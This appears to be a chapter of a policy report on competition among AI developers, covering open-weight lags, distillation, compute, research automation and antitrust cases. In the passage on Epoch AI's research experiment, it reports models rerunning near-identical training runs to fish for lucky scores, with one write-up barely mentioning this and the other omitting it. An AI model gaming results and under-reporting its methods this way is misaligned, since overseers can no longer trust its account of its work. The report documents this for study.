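If rivalry causes the danger, the most direct remedy is to have fewer rivals. Armstrong and colleagues thought the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams would be to encourage them to merge, and that joint projects could also reduce the enmity between teams. In 2018, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any careful project that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did. AGI means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. The promise left OpenAI to decide whether a project was careful enough.

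*Should there be just one western AGI project?* (Hadshar and Davidson, 2024) considers an extreme version of this idea, in which Western countries combine their most advanced AI work in one project, probably with a large role for the American government. Companies in the West would no longer race one another, the project could use their chips and researchers more efficiently, and spies would have fewer places to break into. But a single project might be more bureaucratic and less inventive, because fewer teams would be trying different methods.

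Combining the West's resources might widen its lead over China, which would give it more time to be careful. But China might respond to a huge American project by speeding up its own. An organisation without domestic rivals can also rush for other reasons, such as pressure from a president who wants results before an election.

Hadshar and Davidson thought it very unclear whether a single project would be better overall. They tentatively guessed that it would be worse, because it would increase the risk of power concentration. They preferred to work on making either arrangement safer instead of pushing for a merger.

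Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model leaves out power concentration. In the model, a team without rivals has no reason to take risks, so it chooses complete safety and no disaster occurs. But any AI that works as intended is a success in the model, whatever its owners do with it. People who controlled the only advanced project could use an obedient AI to seize power, and nobody else would have comparable AI to stop them. Several competing projects make that harder, even if they also make an accident more likely. The best number of projects therefore depends partly on whether one is more worried about an accident or a seizure of power.

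Some designs try to avoid this choice. A joint project could carry out only the initial, very expensive stage of training and supply the result to private companies, which would then compete to turn it into products. If the project were banned from selling its own services, it could not charge customers monopoly prices or favour its own applications. This resembles Narechania and Sitaraman's proposal to separate the layers of the industry, but the separation would fall within the model layer.

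Countries could also share control of an AGI project. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out the advantages and drawbacks of this approach and describes a preferred version. Shared control might make it harder for one government to use the project against its rivals or its own citizens. But any such project would need inspectors it could not dismiss, and members willing to enforce its limits even when breaking them would benefit their own country.

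## Does a lead in AI last?

The size of a lead affects prices, power and how much the leader can slow down without being overtaken. Late in 2026 the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed models on general tests. The gap was longer in cybersecurity, and probably longer in every area if one counts unreleased models.

### How far behind the followers are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag by finding the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as high. The scores come from an index that the testing company Artificial Analysis designed to compare models over time. On 3 December, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the newer Fable 5.2 was already at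 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

The 93-day figure depends on when the gap is measured. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. Moonshot had started selling access to Kimi on 23 October (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), only 52 days after Fable 5.1 came out.

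Epoch AI makes similar comparisons with its own indexes, which combine the results of many tests. One index covers general ability and another covers cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses the cybersecurity index. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own cybersecurity tests.

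| Skills and testing organisation | Date | Gap between open-weight and closed models |
|---|---|---|
| General, Epoch AI | October 2025 | 3 months on average |
| General, Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Cybersecurity, AISI | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Cybersecurity, Epoch AI | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025, so on its tests the followers were catching up. Epoch AI's longer figure in October was based on different tests and a different open-weight model, so it doesn't mean they fell back again.

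The measured gap depends heavily on the choice of tests. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, used 17 tests and found a gap of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train their models on questions like those in a public test, sometimes without meaning to, so private tests are probably a better guide to how a model will do on unfamiliar work. The three-month figure may therefore understate the gap.

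Even the past gap between open and closed models is uncertain. *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts the widest gap, nearly ten months, at DeepSeek's V3 model in December 2024, while *How far behind are open models?* puts the narrowest at DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025. The two comparisons use different tests, but the models came out only a month apart, and a single good release can close much of a gap.

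All of these figures leave out unreleased models. Raschka points out that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. For example, a leader might use a new model internally for two months before releasing it, and an open-weight model might match it three months after the release. The public gap would be three months, but the leader would have had that level of ability for five months before outsiders could get it anywhere else. If the follower also used its model privately for a month, the gap between the two companies would be four months.

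A follower's model can be dangerous even when it is half a year behind in cybersecurity. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked backwards from security fixes that had not yet reached users.

### How much of the catching up is copying

If followers keep up mainly through distillation, the leaders could lengthen their lead by making distillation harder. In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (The Next Web, 2026, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). The six companies included DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, whose Kimi model is the basis of the three-month figure.

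Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using it to build competing models. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026), an American official said Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July.

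The indirect evidence is mixed. Ergo is 84 days further behind than Kimi, which could be because Chinese developers distil more freely than Amazon does or because Moonshot is better at training models. Kimi's scores suggest that it is more than a copy. On another Artificial Analysis index in October, it scored 55, behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 but ahead of Fable 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, all at 53. A model trained only to imitate one of those three would be unlikely to outscore it. But Moonshot could have distilled several models, or used distillation for most of Kimi's ability and its own training for the rest.

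Leaders can limit distillation by banning accounts that seem to be collecting training data, hiding a model's reasoning, or delaying a release. These measures have drawbacks: bans can block honest customers, hidden reasoning makes mistakes harder to find, and a model earns nothing until it is released. The best test of how much distillation matters would be to measure the followers' lag before and after several leaders tighten their rules. If the lag grew from three months to six, copying would have accounted for much of the followers' progress. If it hardly changed, restrictions on distillation would be a weak way to protect a lead.

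### Chips, money and changes at the top

Chinese developers are only a few months behind American companies on tests, despite having far fewer chips. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China, a sevenfold difference. The true Chinese share may be a little higher, because trade data suggest that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips through Malaysia (Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Chips may matter more for things other than test results, such as serving large numbers of customers or running thousands of AI researchers at once.

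The leaders are spending as if more compute will decide the race. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending by late October 2026, according to a Bloomberg count (The Next Web, 2026, *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*). The total includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI. Few newcomers could raise even a small part of that sum.

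But a lead in compute is expensive to keep. Bogaart and colleagues note that new capacity has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If the world's total stock grows at the same rate, a company that owns 25% of it and stops buying will own 10% a year later. Google, with about a quarter of the world's compute and a profitable advertising business, can afford to keep buying for longer than a company that depends on selling AI.

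Anthropic is in a riskier position. In a November securities filing, it disclosed about $895 billion in future commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure (Fortune, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Revenue that quarter was $17 billion, and at that rate the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue. They are reasonable if revenue keeps multiplying (it had been $1.4 billion a year earlier), but quarter-over-quarter growth had slowed from about 144% to 47%. In the coin-tossing game described earlier, large stakes made players drop out quickly, and the leader could be one of them.

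The lead in AI has changed hands often since 2023, when GPT-4 stayed ahead for a long time. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch AI's general index in October 2026. Gemini 4 Argon was closer to the top than any Google model since February. Within three weeks, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 had set a new record of 174, eight points above Gemini 4 Argon. That single release opened a gap as large as the average gap between open-weight and closed models earlier in the year.

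The leader also depends on the test. On 6 October the ranking in Vals AI's *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks*, which covers work in areas such as finance and software, had six companies in the first six places:

| Company | Best-ranked model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 4 Argon | 68.9% |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 67.0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 63.1% |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.3 Max | 58.2% |
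| Xiaomi | MiMo V2.6 Pro | 55.2% |
| SpaceXAI | Grok 4.7 | 55.0% |

Xiaomi, better known for its phones, is a recent entrant, and Amazon has started competing in open-weight models with Ergo. But Microsoft, Amazon and Google hired away the leaders of Inflection, Adept and Character.ai in 2024, and xAI now rents a whole data centre to Anthropic. Companies can still enter, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stayed near the top, though their order has changed. Their lead as a group has lasted much longer than the short leads each has held individually.

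AI revenue is concentrated in fewer companies than technical ability is, and open-weight models and Chinese developers still earn only a small part of it. A developer that matches an older model wins the customers who were satisfied with that model, but the customers who pay most have often moved to a newer one. Interconnects, a newsletter by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, describes open models as in "perpetual catch-up" for this reason. Because revenue pays for chips and researchers, a commercial lead could outlast a technical one.

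Customers may also help closed developers more directly. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that these developers could pull ahead by training models continuously on users' feedback. Goldstein and Salib thought that reinforcement learning had made users less important to a developer, but if this suggestion is right, reinforcement learning could make users important again.

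### Whether AI research widens the lead

A leader is more likely to pull away if its AI can do AI research. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested how well AI models do one part of that work, choosing experiments and learning from the results. They wrote eight research tasks, including some on selecting training data and on making models resist hostile instructions. The model being tested proposed an experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote and ran the code, and the tested model used the results to plan the next experiment. Claude Opus 4.8 did the coding for every model tested, so a model could not do well just by being a better programmer.

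Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on a single H100 chip. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, and compared each model with the best human attempt. The experts worked under the same limits and without AI advice on their experiments. A model that took 20 hours to reach a score the expert reached in 40 was twice as efficient.

Opus 5.5 did best. It was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, taking about 17 hours to do what an expert does in 40. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the model very probably beat the experts, but by an uncertain margin. An average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human. The best models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

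The quality of the final results improved far more slowly. It doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no sign of speeding up. Both trends are possible because most of the easy gains on a task come early. A slightly better series of experiments can reach the expert's score many hours sooner and still finish only a little higher. The two trends have very different implications for a follower:

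| Leader's advantage if the trend continues | Over a follower 3 months behind | Over a follower 6 months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency, doubling every 3 months | 2 times | 4 times |
| Final results, doubling every 14.6 months | 1.15 times | 1.33 times |

Efficiency matters more when a developer has plenty of good ideas but too few chips to test them, while final results matter more when good ideas are scarce. Neither row shows a growing lead, because steady doubling keeps a follower the same multiple behind. Followers can also pay to use Opus 5.5 in their own research.

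The tasks were also easier than real research in some ways, since each came with a quick and reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. They also looked for original ideas in 540 of the models' official submissions and found none with a genuinely new component, but the human experts' submissions had none either.

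In an Epoch AI experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of chip time to invent a new way of improving a trained model (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Epoch AI compared their results with SDPO, a recent method by human researchers in which a model teaches itself from its past mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper that introduced SDPO or could use the internet.

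Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous assessment, but its method slowed training, and Owen and Bye lowered the figure to 15% after accounting for the slowdown. Even this small improvement seems to have come from older methods. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until a lucky one raised their scores. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's omitted them.

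The SDPO paper was probably in the newer models' training data, but they still failed to match its results. GPT-6 Astra did best by partly rebuilding the method, while Fable 5.1 tried the method and gave up after several bad results. Fable 5 also fell short, even with access to the paper. This suggests that knowing a rival's method is not enough to reproduce its results, which matters for companies trying to catch up as well as for automated research.

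Epoch AI's test used only one invention, SDPO, which had already worked. Many human researchers with 3,000 hours of chip time would also fail to find something as good, so the test doesn't measure how far the models are behind an ordinary research team. But the result fits the other evidence. *TasteVal* rewards good combinations of known methods, which current models can produce quickly, while Epoch AI's test required a new method.

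Models are also weaker at deciding what to work on. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI research proposals with the papers that human researchers later published. The AI systems were fairly good at finding the directions a field was taking and worse at turning them into specific approaches. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), Fable 5 had to pick the better of two AI safety proposals. It agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the researchers agreed with one another an estimated 77% of the time.

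AI can speed up research by writing code and running experiments faster, even if it invents nothing. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had staff inside Anthropic for eleven weeks to study this. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, though 1.3 or three times as fast would not have surprised it. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up.

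METR relied partly on an index of test scores, on which Anthropic's progress was 1.9 times as fast as before. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR offered two explanations for the difference that don't require Anthropic to be pulling away. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or other developers may tune their models more closely to the tests.

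Much of the evidence about whether a lead in AI lasts is secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it was protecting information "that could accelerate other AI developers". If so, Anthropic knows useful things about research that its rivals don't, and test scores alone would not reveal this advantage.

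So far the gap between released models has not grown much. On Epoch AI's general index, open-weight models trailed the leading models by an average of about 7 points in an October 2025 estimate and 8 points in an estimate for early 2026. If the lead were compounding, that gap should grow even if the delay in months stayed the same. But both averages predate the summer of 2026, when Amodei thought progress had become drastically faster.

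### Prices and power

The evidence on prices mostly supports Goldstein and Salib. The price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology, according to research that Stewart summarises. Kimi costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, half the price of Opus 5.5. The saving may be smaller in practice, because Kimi tends to write at length. In Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, it used 150 million tokens on a set of tests, compared with 87 million for the median model. Kimi still gives many customers a cheaper alternative within months, which limits what the leader can charge.

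It gives less protection to customers who need the very best model or find it hard to switch. Measuring a leader's market power over them would require tracking its profit margin on each model, before research costs, after a rival releases an equally good one. If the margin falls quickly, the rival is limiting the price. If it stays high, habit or the difficulty of switching is protecting the leader even though it has no technical advantage. A company's overall profit doesn't measure this market power, because a developer with large margins on its current model can still lose money by spending heavily on the next one. Anthropic's operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, for example, doesn't rule out large margins on its models.

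Power depends more on what a company can do with a model that nobody else has. The decisive measurement would be the gap in ability, over several generations, between a developer's best private model and the best model available to its rivals and to governments. Outside evaluators could measure this gap by giving every leading developer's private models the same tests and recording when each first reached a given score. They would also have to measure how much those models speed up research, since a private model that is only slightly better at most work could be much better at building its successor. If the gap stayed about the same while research sped up, a runaway leader would look unlikely. If the gap kept growing, one company could be gaining a lasting advantage even while its customers paid less every year.

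## What antitrust can and cannot reach

If one developer's lead lasts, its legality under American antitrust law will depend on how the company gained it. A monopoly won with better models is legal. Courts and officials can act against exclusive deals and mergers, but partnerships and the hiring of whole teams often escape antitrust action.

### Winning with a better product

Alcoa supplied about 90% of the new aluminium sold in the United States when the government sued it in 1937. Judge Hand accepted that the law should not punish a company for competing successfully, but he ruled against Alcoa because it had kept building capacity before customers needed it. Any newcomer would have faced a large, experienced company ready to supply the new demand.

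On that reasoning, a leading developer that secured chips and electricity years in advance might break the law just by planning well. Later decisions have been more lenient. In 1980 the FTC dismissed its own case against DuPont, which had found a cheaper way to make a white pigment and was building enough capacity to take most of the market's growth. The commissioners thought DuPont was simply using its cost advantage. A developer with a cheaper training method could expect similar treatment.

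The modern test for monopolisation comes from *United States v. Grinnell* (1966). Grinnell controlled three companies that together had 87% of the market for burglar and fire alarms monitored from a central station. It lost because its companies had bought out competitors and divided up territories. A monopoly that comes from luck, which the Supreme Court called "historic accident", is lawful. If several equally good AI developers took huge risks and only one survived, as in the coin-tossing game, the survivor would have a lawful monopoly.

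*Verizon v. Trinko* (2004) protects monopolists that refuse to help their rivals. Verizon owned the local telephone network in New York, and a 1996 law required it to let competitors use the network. A law firm that bought service from one of those competitors complained that Verizon was filling the competitors' orders slowly to drive their customers away. The Supreme Court held that this would not violate the Sherman Act even if it were true. It reasoned that forced sharing gives both the monopolist and its rivals less incentive to build, and requires judges to set the terms of sharing, which they are poorly equipped to do.

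The main exception to a company's right to refuse to deal with rivals comes from *Aspen Skiing* (1985). A company that ran three of the four ski mountains at Aspen ended a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth, then refused to sell its own lift tickets to that owner even at full price. It lost because it had given up sales to hurt a rival. In June 2025, Anthropic did something slightly similar when it cut much of the coding company Windsurf's direct access to Claude after reports that OpenAI would buy Windsurf. Anthropic had no monopoly, so the exception did not apply. A monopolist might lose such a case if it had turned away profitable business only to weaken a competitor, but probably not if it had needed its chips to serve other customers.

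Under *Trinko*, a monopolist could usually keep its best model to itself or refuse to serve companies it suspected of distillation. The Court also thought antitrust added less where a regulator already supervised access, so utility-style regulation of AI could limit antitrust suits.

Low prices are hard to attack too. In *Brooke Group* (1993), the Supreme Court required proof that a price was below some appropriate measure of cost, and that the company was likely to recover its losses later by charging more. In the earlier example, a model costs $1 per unit to serve and another $0.50 per unit to train. A leader that charges $1.20 loses money overall, but an American court would probably compare the price only with the $1, because the company has already spent the money on training. EU law is stricter. A dominant company that charged $1.20 would break it if the company was trying to eliminate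 a competitor, even without proof that it could recover its losses.

### Exclusive deals and the Google search case

Google handled about 90% of American searches for years, according to the Department of Justice. It paid Apple, phone makers and wireless carriers billions of dollars to make Google the default search engine on their devices. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) describes how these deals kept rivals weak. Other search engines received too few queries to learn which results people wanted. Google could raise its advertising prices, often by 5% to 15% at a time so that advertisers would mistake the increases for normal fluctuations. It then used the profits to pay for the next deals. Narechania expected a similar feedback loop in machine learning, but Google relied on both the loop and payments to keep competitors from reaching users.

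The case took so long that the technology changed while it was going on:

| Date | The search case | AI at the time |
|---|---|---|
| October 2020 | The government sues | OpenAI's GPT-3 is four months old |
| September to November 2023 | Trial on whether Google broke the law | GPT-4 is well ahead of its rivals |
| August 2024 | Judge Amit Mehta rules that Google is an illegal monopolist | Several developers have caught up with GPT-4 |
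| April to May 2025 | Hearing on remedies | DeepSeek has released V3 and R1 |
| September 2025 | Mehta decides on remedies | GPT-5 is a month old |
| January to February 2026 | Google appeals, and then the government does | Open-weight models are about four months behind |

No witness at the 2023 trial described generative AI as a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the 2025 hearing made it central to the case. Eddy Cue, an Apple executive, testified that Google searches in Apple's browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years, probably because of chatbots.

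Mehta therefore extended the remedies to AI. Google may not make exclusive deals for its Gemini app or stop a phone maker from offering ChatGPT or Claude alongside it. It may not require a phone maker to take Gemini to get Google's app store, which would be tying (supplying one product only to customers who also take another). It also may not make payments conditional on keeping Gemini in place for more than a year.

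Google must also share parts of its search index, and some data on how people use its results, with qualified competitors. Mehta rewrote the definition of a competitor so that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity could qualify. Chatbots use search engines to look up facts, and Google had turned down OpenAI's request for a partnership of this kind. Under *Trinko*, a company can usually refuse such requests, but once it has broken the law, a court can make it share to take away what it gained by doing so.

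The government had asked for much more, but Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser because Google had not used Chrome to impose the illegal deals. He also let Google keep paying for placement, as long as the deals are not exclusive, because he thought a ban would badly hurt many of the companies that receive the money.

He also refused to ban self-preferencing, in which a company favours its own products, as Google does when it builds Gemini into Chrome. The government had never proved that the practice was illegal. In the same case, some states had complained that Google's advertising tool offered features for Google's own advertising platform that it did not offer for Microsoft's. They lost, partly because Google had no duty to help Microsoft. But self-preferencing by a monopolist can be illegal. In 2001 an appeals court ruled against Microsoft for, among other things, making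 its browser hard to remove from Windows, which protected the Windows monopoly from a rival browser.

The remedies do little about Google's investments in other AI companies. In November 2024 the government wanted Google to sell them, including its stake in Anthropic. By March 2025 it was asking only for advance notice of new deals, including ones too small for the usual reporting rules. Judge Mehta refused this because the case had not involved any illegal acquisition.

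His findings also suggest that a similar case against a leading AI developer would be hard to bring. OpenAI calculated that ChatGPT had about 85% of the American chatbot market in December 2024, compared with 7% for Gemini and 3% for Claude. Google's estimates of daily queries in March 2025 imply that ChatGPT had a share of about 71% among six chatbots. Both figures are above the 60 to 64% that Judge Hand doubted was enough for a monopoly. Yet Mehta found the industry highly competitive, because new companies kept entering, investors were willing to fund them and no model stayed far ahead. He was not deciding whether OpenAI had a monopoly, but anyone who sued OpenAI would have to answer the same evidence.

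Both sides have appealed. Google wants the appeals court to overturn the whole decision, and MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) quotes its argument that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws". MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reports that the government wants the court to stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others. According to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*, the two sides jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026, more than six years after the government sued.

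### Mergers, partnerships and hired teams

Delay matters less in merger cases, because the companies usually have to wait for officials to investigate before they can combine. In September 2020 Nvidia agreed to buy Arm, whose chip designs many of Nvidia's rivals use, for $40 billion. British and European officials were already investigating the deal when the FTC sued in December 2021, and Nvidia dropped it about ten weeks after the suit. Nvidia could not combine with Arm during the dispute, whereas Google kept its exclusive deals while the search case was being argued.

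The waiting rules cover purchases of voting shares and other assets above a minimum size, which was $126.4 million in 2025. They generally don't cover hiring people, taking a non-exclusive licence or buying shares without votes. Large companies have used all of these methods:

| Buyer and target | Date | What the buyer got | Reported price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection AI | March 2024 | A licence and most of the staff | $650 million |
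| Amazon and Adept | June 2024 | A licence and much of the team | Undisclosed |
| Google and Character.AI | August 2024 | A licence, the founders and some researchers | $2.7 billion |
| Meta and Scale AI | June 2025 | 49% of the company without votes, and its chief executive | $14.3 billion |
| Google and Windsurf | July 2025 | A licence, the chief executive and some researchers | $2.4 billion |
| Nvidia and Groq, a chip designer | December 2025 | A licence, the chief executive and other staff | $20 billion |

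SpaceX's purchase of xAI in February 2026 was an ordinary acquisition, but it did not remove an independent competitor from the race, because Musk already ran both companies.

Antitrust law applies to the deals in the table. The government can challenge an acquisition that the companies did not have to report, and it can argue that a licence and a team together amount to a business. But if officials first hear of a deal from the news, the engineers may already have changed jobs, and although a court can cancel the licence, it can't order them to return to their old employer.

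Partnerships with cloud companies raise a different problem, because the smaller company remains independent but may come to rely on a competitor. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, which the FTC's staff published in January 2025, examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and those of Amazon and Google with Anthropic. The cloud companies had invested more than $20 billion in total in return for shares in the developers, rights to some of their revenue and varying degrees of influence over their decisions. The developers had agreed to spend much of the money on their partners' cloud services.

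The staff were concerned that the partnerships could leave other developers short of chips and engineers, make it expensive for OpenAI or Anthropic to switch cloud providers, and give the cloud companies confidential information about a competitor's technology. The report did not conclude that any of the partnerships was illegal.

von Thun (2023), in *Monopoly Power Is the Elephant in the Room in the AI Debate*, compared such partnerships to "killer acquisitions", in which a large company buys a small one before it becomes a threat. Max von Thun works for the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies. He thought cloud companies were buying insurance: if their own models failed, they would still profit from someone else's.

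Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined five of these deals and let all of them stand:

| Deal | Decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Mistral AI, a French developer | May 2024 | Microsoft had gained too little influence |
| Microsoft and Inflection AI | September 2024 | It was a merger, but Inflection was a weak competitor |
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024 | Anthropic's British business was too small |
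| Google and Anthropic | November 2024 | Google had not gained enough influence |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025 | Microsoft already had influence but had not gained control |

The Inflection decision matters most for future cases, because the CMA treated hiring a team, together with a licence, as a merger. A company therefore can't avoid British merger law just by hiring people instead of buying their employer. The Amazon decision shows a weakness in the rules, since sales in Britain are a poor guide to how important a young AI developer might become.

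Von Thun's fear that partnerships would trap developers has not come true so far. In October 2025 Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power, and a few days later OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon. Anthropic buys compute from several competing companies. But both developers were successful enough to bargain. A developer with fewer customers and only one investor might not be able to leave its partner.

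### Why the FTC lost against Meta

The government can challenge an acquisition after it closes, but the Meta case shows how hard this is. Meta, then called Facebook, bought Instagram for $1 billion in 2012 and WhatsApp for $19 billion in 2014. The FTC let both deals go ahead, then sued in December 2020, arguing that Facebook had bought the two companies to protect a monopoly.

The FTC claimed that Meta dominated "personal social networking services", which people use to keep up with friends and family. It counted Snapchat as a competitor, but not TikTok or YouTube. In November 2025, Judge James Boasberg ruled that the FTC had to prove Meta had a monopoly at the time of the trial, whatever power it might have had earlier, because the law the FTC sued under lets it ask a court to stop a current or imminent violation, not to punish a past one.

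Boasberg found no present monopoly because Meta's apps had become much more like TikTok. Facebook users spent only 17% of their time on the app looking at friends' posts, and Instagram users only 7%. He also noted that when India banned TikTok, and when Meta's apps went down for several hours, many people switched to other video and social apps, including ones that the FTC had left out of the market. Competition from TikTok alone was enough to defeat the FTC's case, though Boasberg remarked that his early opinions had not even mentioned the app.

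MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026) reports that the FTC has asked an appeals court to reinstate its lawsuit. Meta replies that friends' posts now make up less than 15% of posts in Facebook's main feed and 5% in Instagram's, according to MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026).

If the ruling stands, it will be hard to challenge a past AI acquisition. Suppose a leading developer bought a promising rival in 2027 and the FTC sued two years later. By the time of the trial, another company with a different kind of product might have caught up, and the court could find that the developer had no monopoly. That would be the right result if the new competitor had made up for the competition lost in the deal. But the court might never learn what the acquired company would have achieved on its own.

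The FTC would have a better chance if it challenged the deal under section 7 of the Clayton Act before it closed. It would then have to show only that competition would probably suffer, not that the buyer had a monopoly.

### Europe's advance rules

The European Union has tried to avoid these long cases with the Digital Markets Act, whose main duties began to apply in March 2024. It sets rules in advance for "gatekeepers", large companies that other businesses depend on to reach customers. The European Commission presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it runs a service with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU, and either has at least €7.5 billion in yearly EU revenue or is worth at least €75 billion. The service must be on the Act's list, which includes search engines, operating systems, cloud computing and virtual assistants.

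The Act requires several things that Mehta refused to order:

| Measure | Mehta's ruling | Digital Markets Act |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing search data with rivals | Ordered | Required |
| Screens where users choose a search engine | Refused | Required |
| A ban on favouring one's own services | Refused | Applies to rankings |
| Advance notice of small technology acquisitions | Refused | Required |

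The Commission also doesn't have to prove that a gatekeeper's conduct has harmed competition before the rules apply. It opened investigations of Apple and Meta in March 2024 and fined them €500 million and €200 million in April 2025. That took 13 months, compared with almost five years from complaint to remedy in the search case. But companies can still appeal the fines and dispute what compliance means.

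The Act's list of services does not include AI models as such, so a developer that sells access to a model through a programming interface could be extremely important and still fall outside the Act. A chatbot might count as a virtual assistant or a search engine, which are both on the list. Britain has a similar system, under which officials write separate rules for each large company. In October 2025 the CMA brought Google's search engine under that system, including the AI summaries at the top of its results but not the Gemini assistant.

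European officials can also act quickly under ordinary competition law. Meta planned to ban rival general-purpose chatbots from the business version of WhatsApp in January 2026, while keeping its own. In December 2025 Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the ban while the investigation continued. American courts can issue temporary orders too, but the government must usually persuade a judge that it is likely to win the case.

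### What remains out of reach

Delay is the most obvious limit. The Google search case took 1,778 days from complaint to remedies, about 19 times the 93 days by which the best open-weight model recently trailed the best closed ones. Reason Foundation's *Google avoids court-ordered breakup as AI revitalizes competition* argues from the case that antitrust is poorly suited to fast-moving markets, because AI did more to challenge Google than the lawsuit did. That is partly right, but new technology can threaten a monopoly for years without ending it, and no competitor had taken market share from Google in search when Judge Mehta ruled in 2025.

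Winning a case doesn't guarantee that competition will return, either. In search, state officials complain that Google remains "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. Google can outbid a new company because it can offer phone makers a share of much larger revenue. Cloudwards' *Google Avoids Harshest Measures In Landmark Antitrust Case* reports that Mehta said he would reconsider a ban on payments if competition did not recover. That would mean more hearings, and in October 2026 the two sides were still arguing about how to carry out the first remedies.

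Breaking up a company would be a more lasting remedy, but before ordering it, judges want stronger proof that the illegal conduct caused the dominance. A second federal court has since ruled that Google illegally monopolised parts of online advertising but, like the first, refused to break the company up. Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* reports that American enforcers, counting the Meta case, have lost all three of their recent attempts to break up large technology companies.

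Foreign companies create another difficulty. American law can apply to conduct abroad that directly and substantially affects American commerce, but a court has little power over a developer with no offices, staff or bank accounts in the country. If a Chinese developer gave away a model at a loss, an American rival might be unable to stop it. American companies can also argue against enforcement on the grounds that weakening Google or OpenAI might help China take the lead. Corrigan disagrees, arguing that a few companies building similar models share the same blind spots and that more variety might have produced an American DeepSeek. Nobody can know whether it would have, but Chinese developers have shown that a different approach could succeed.

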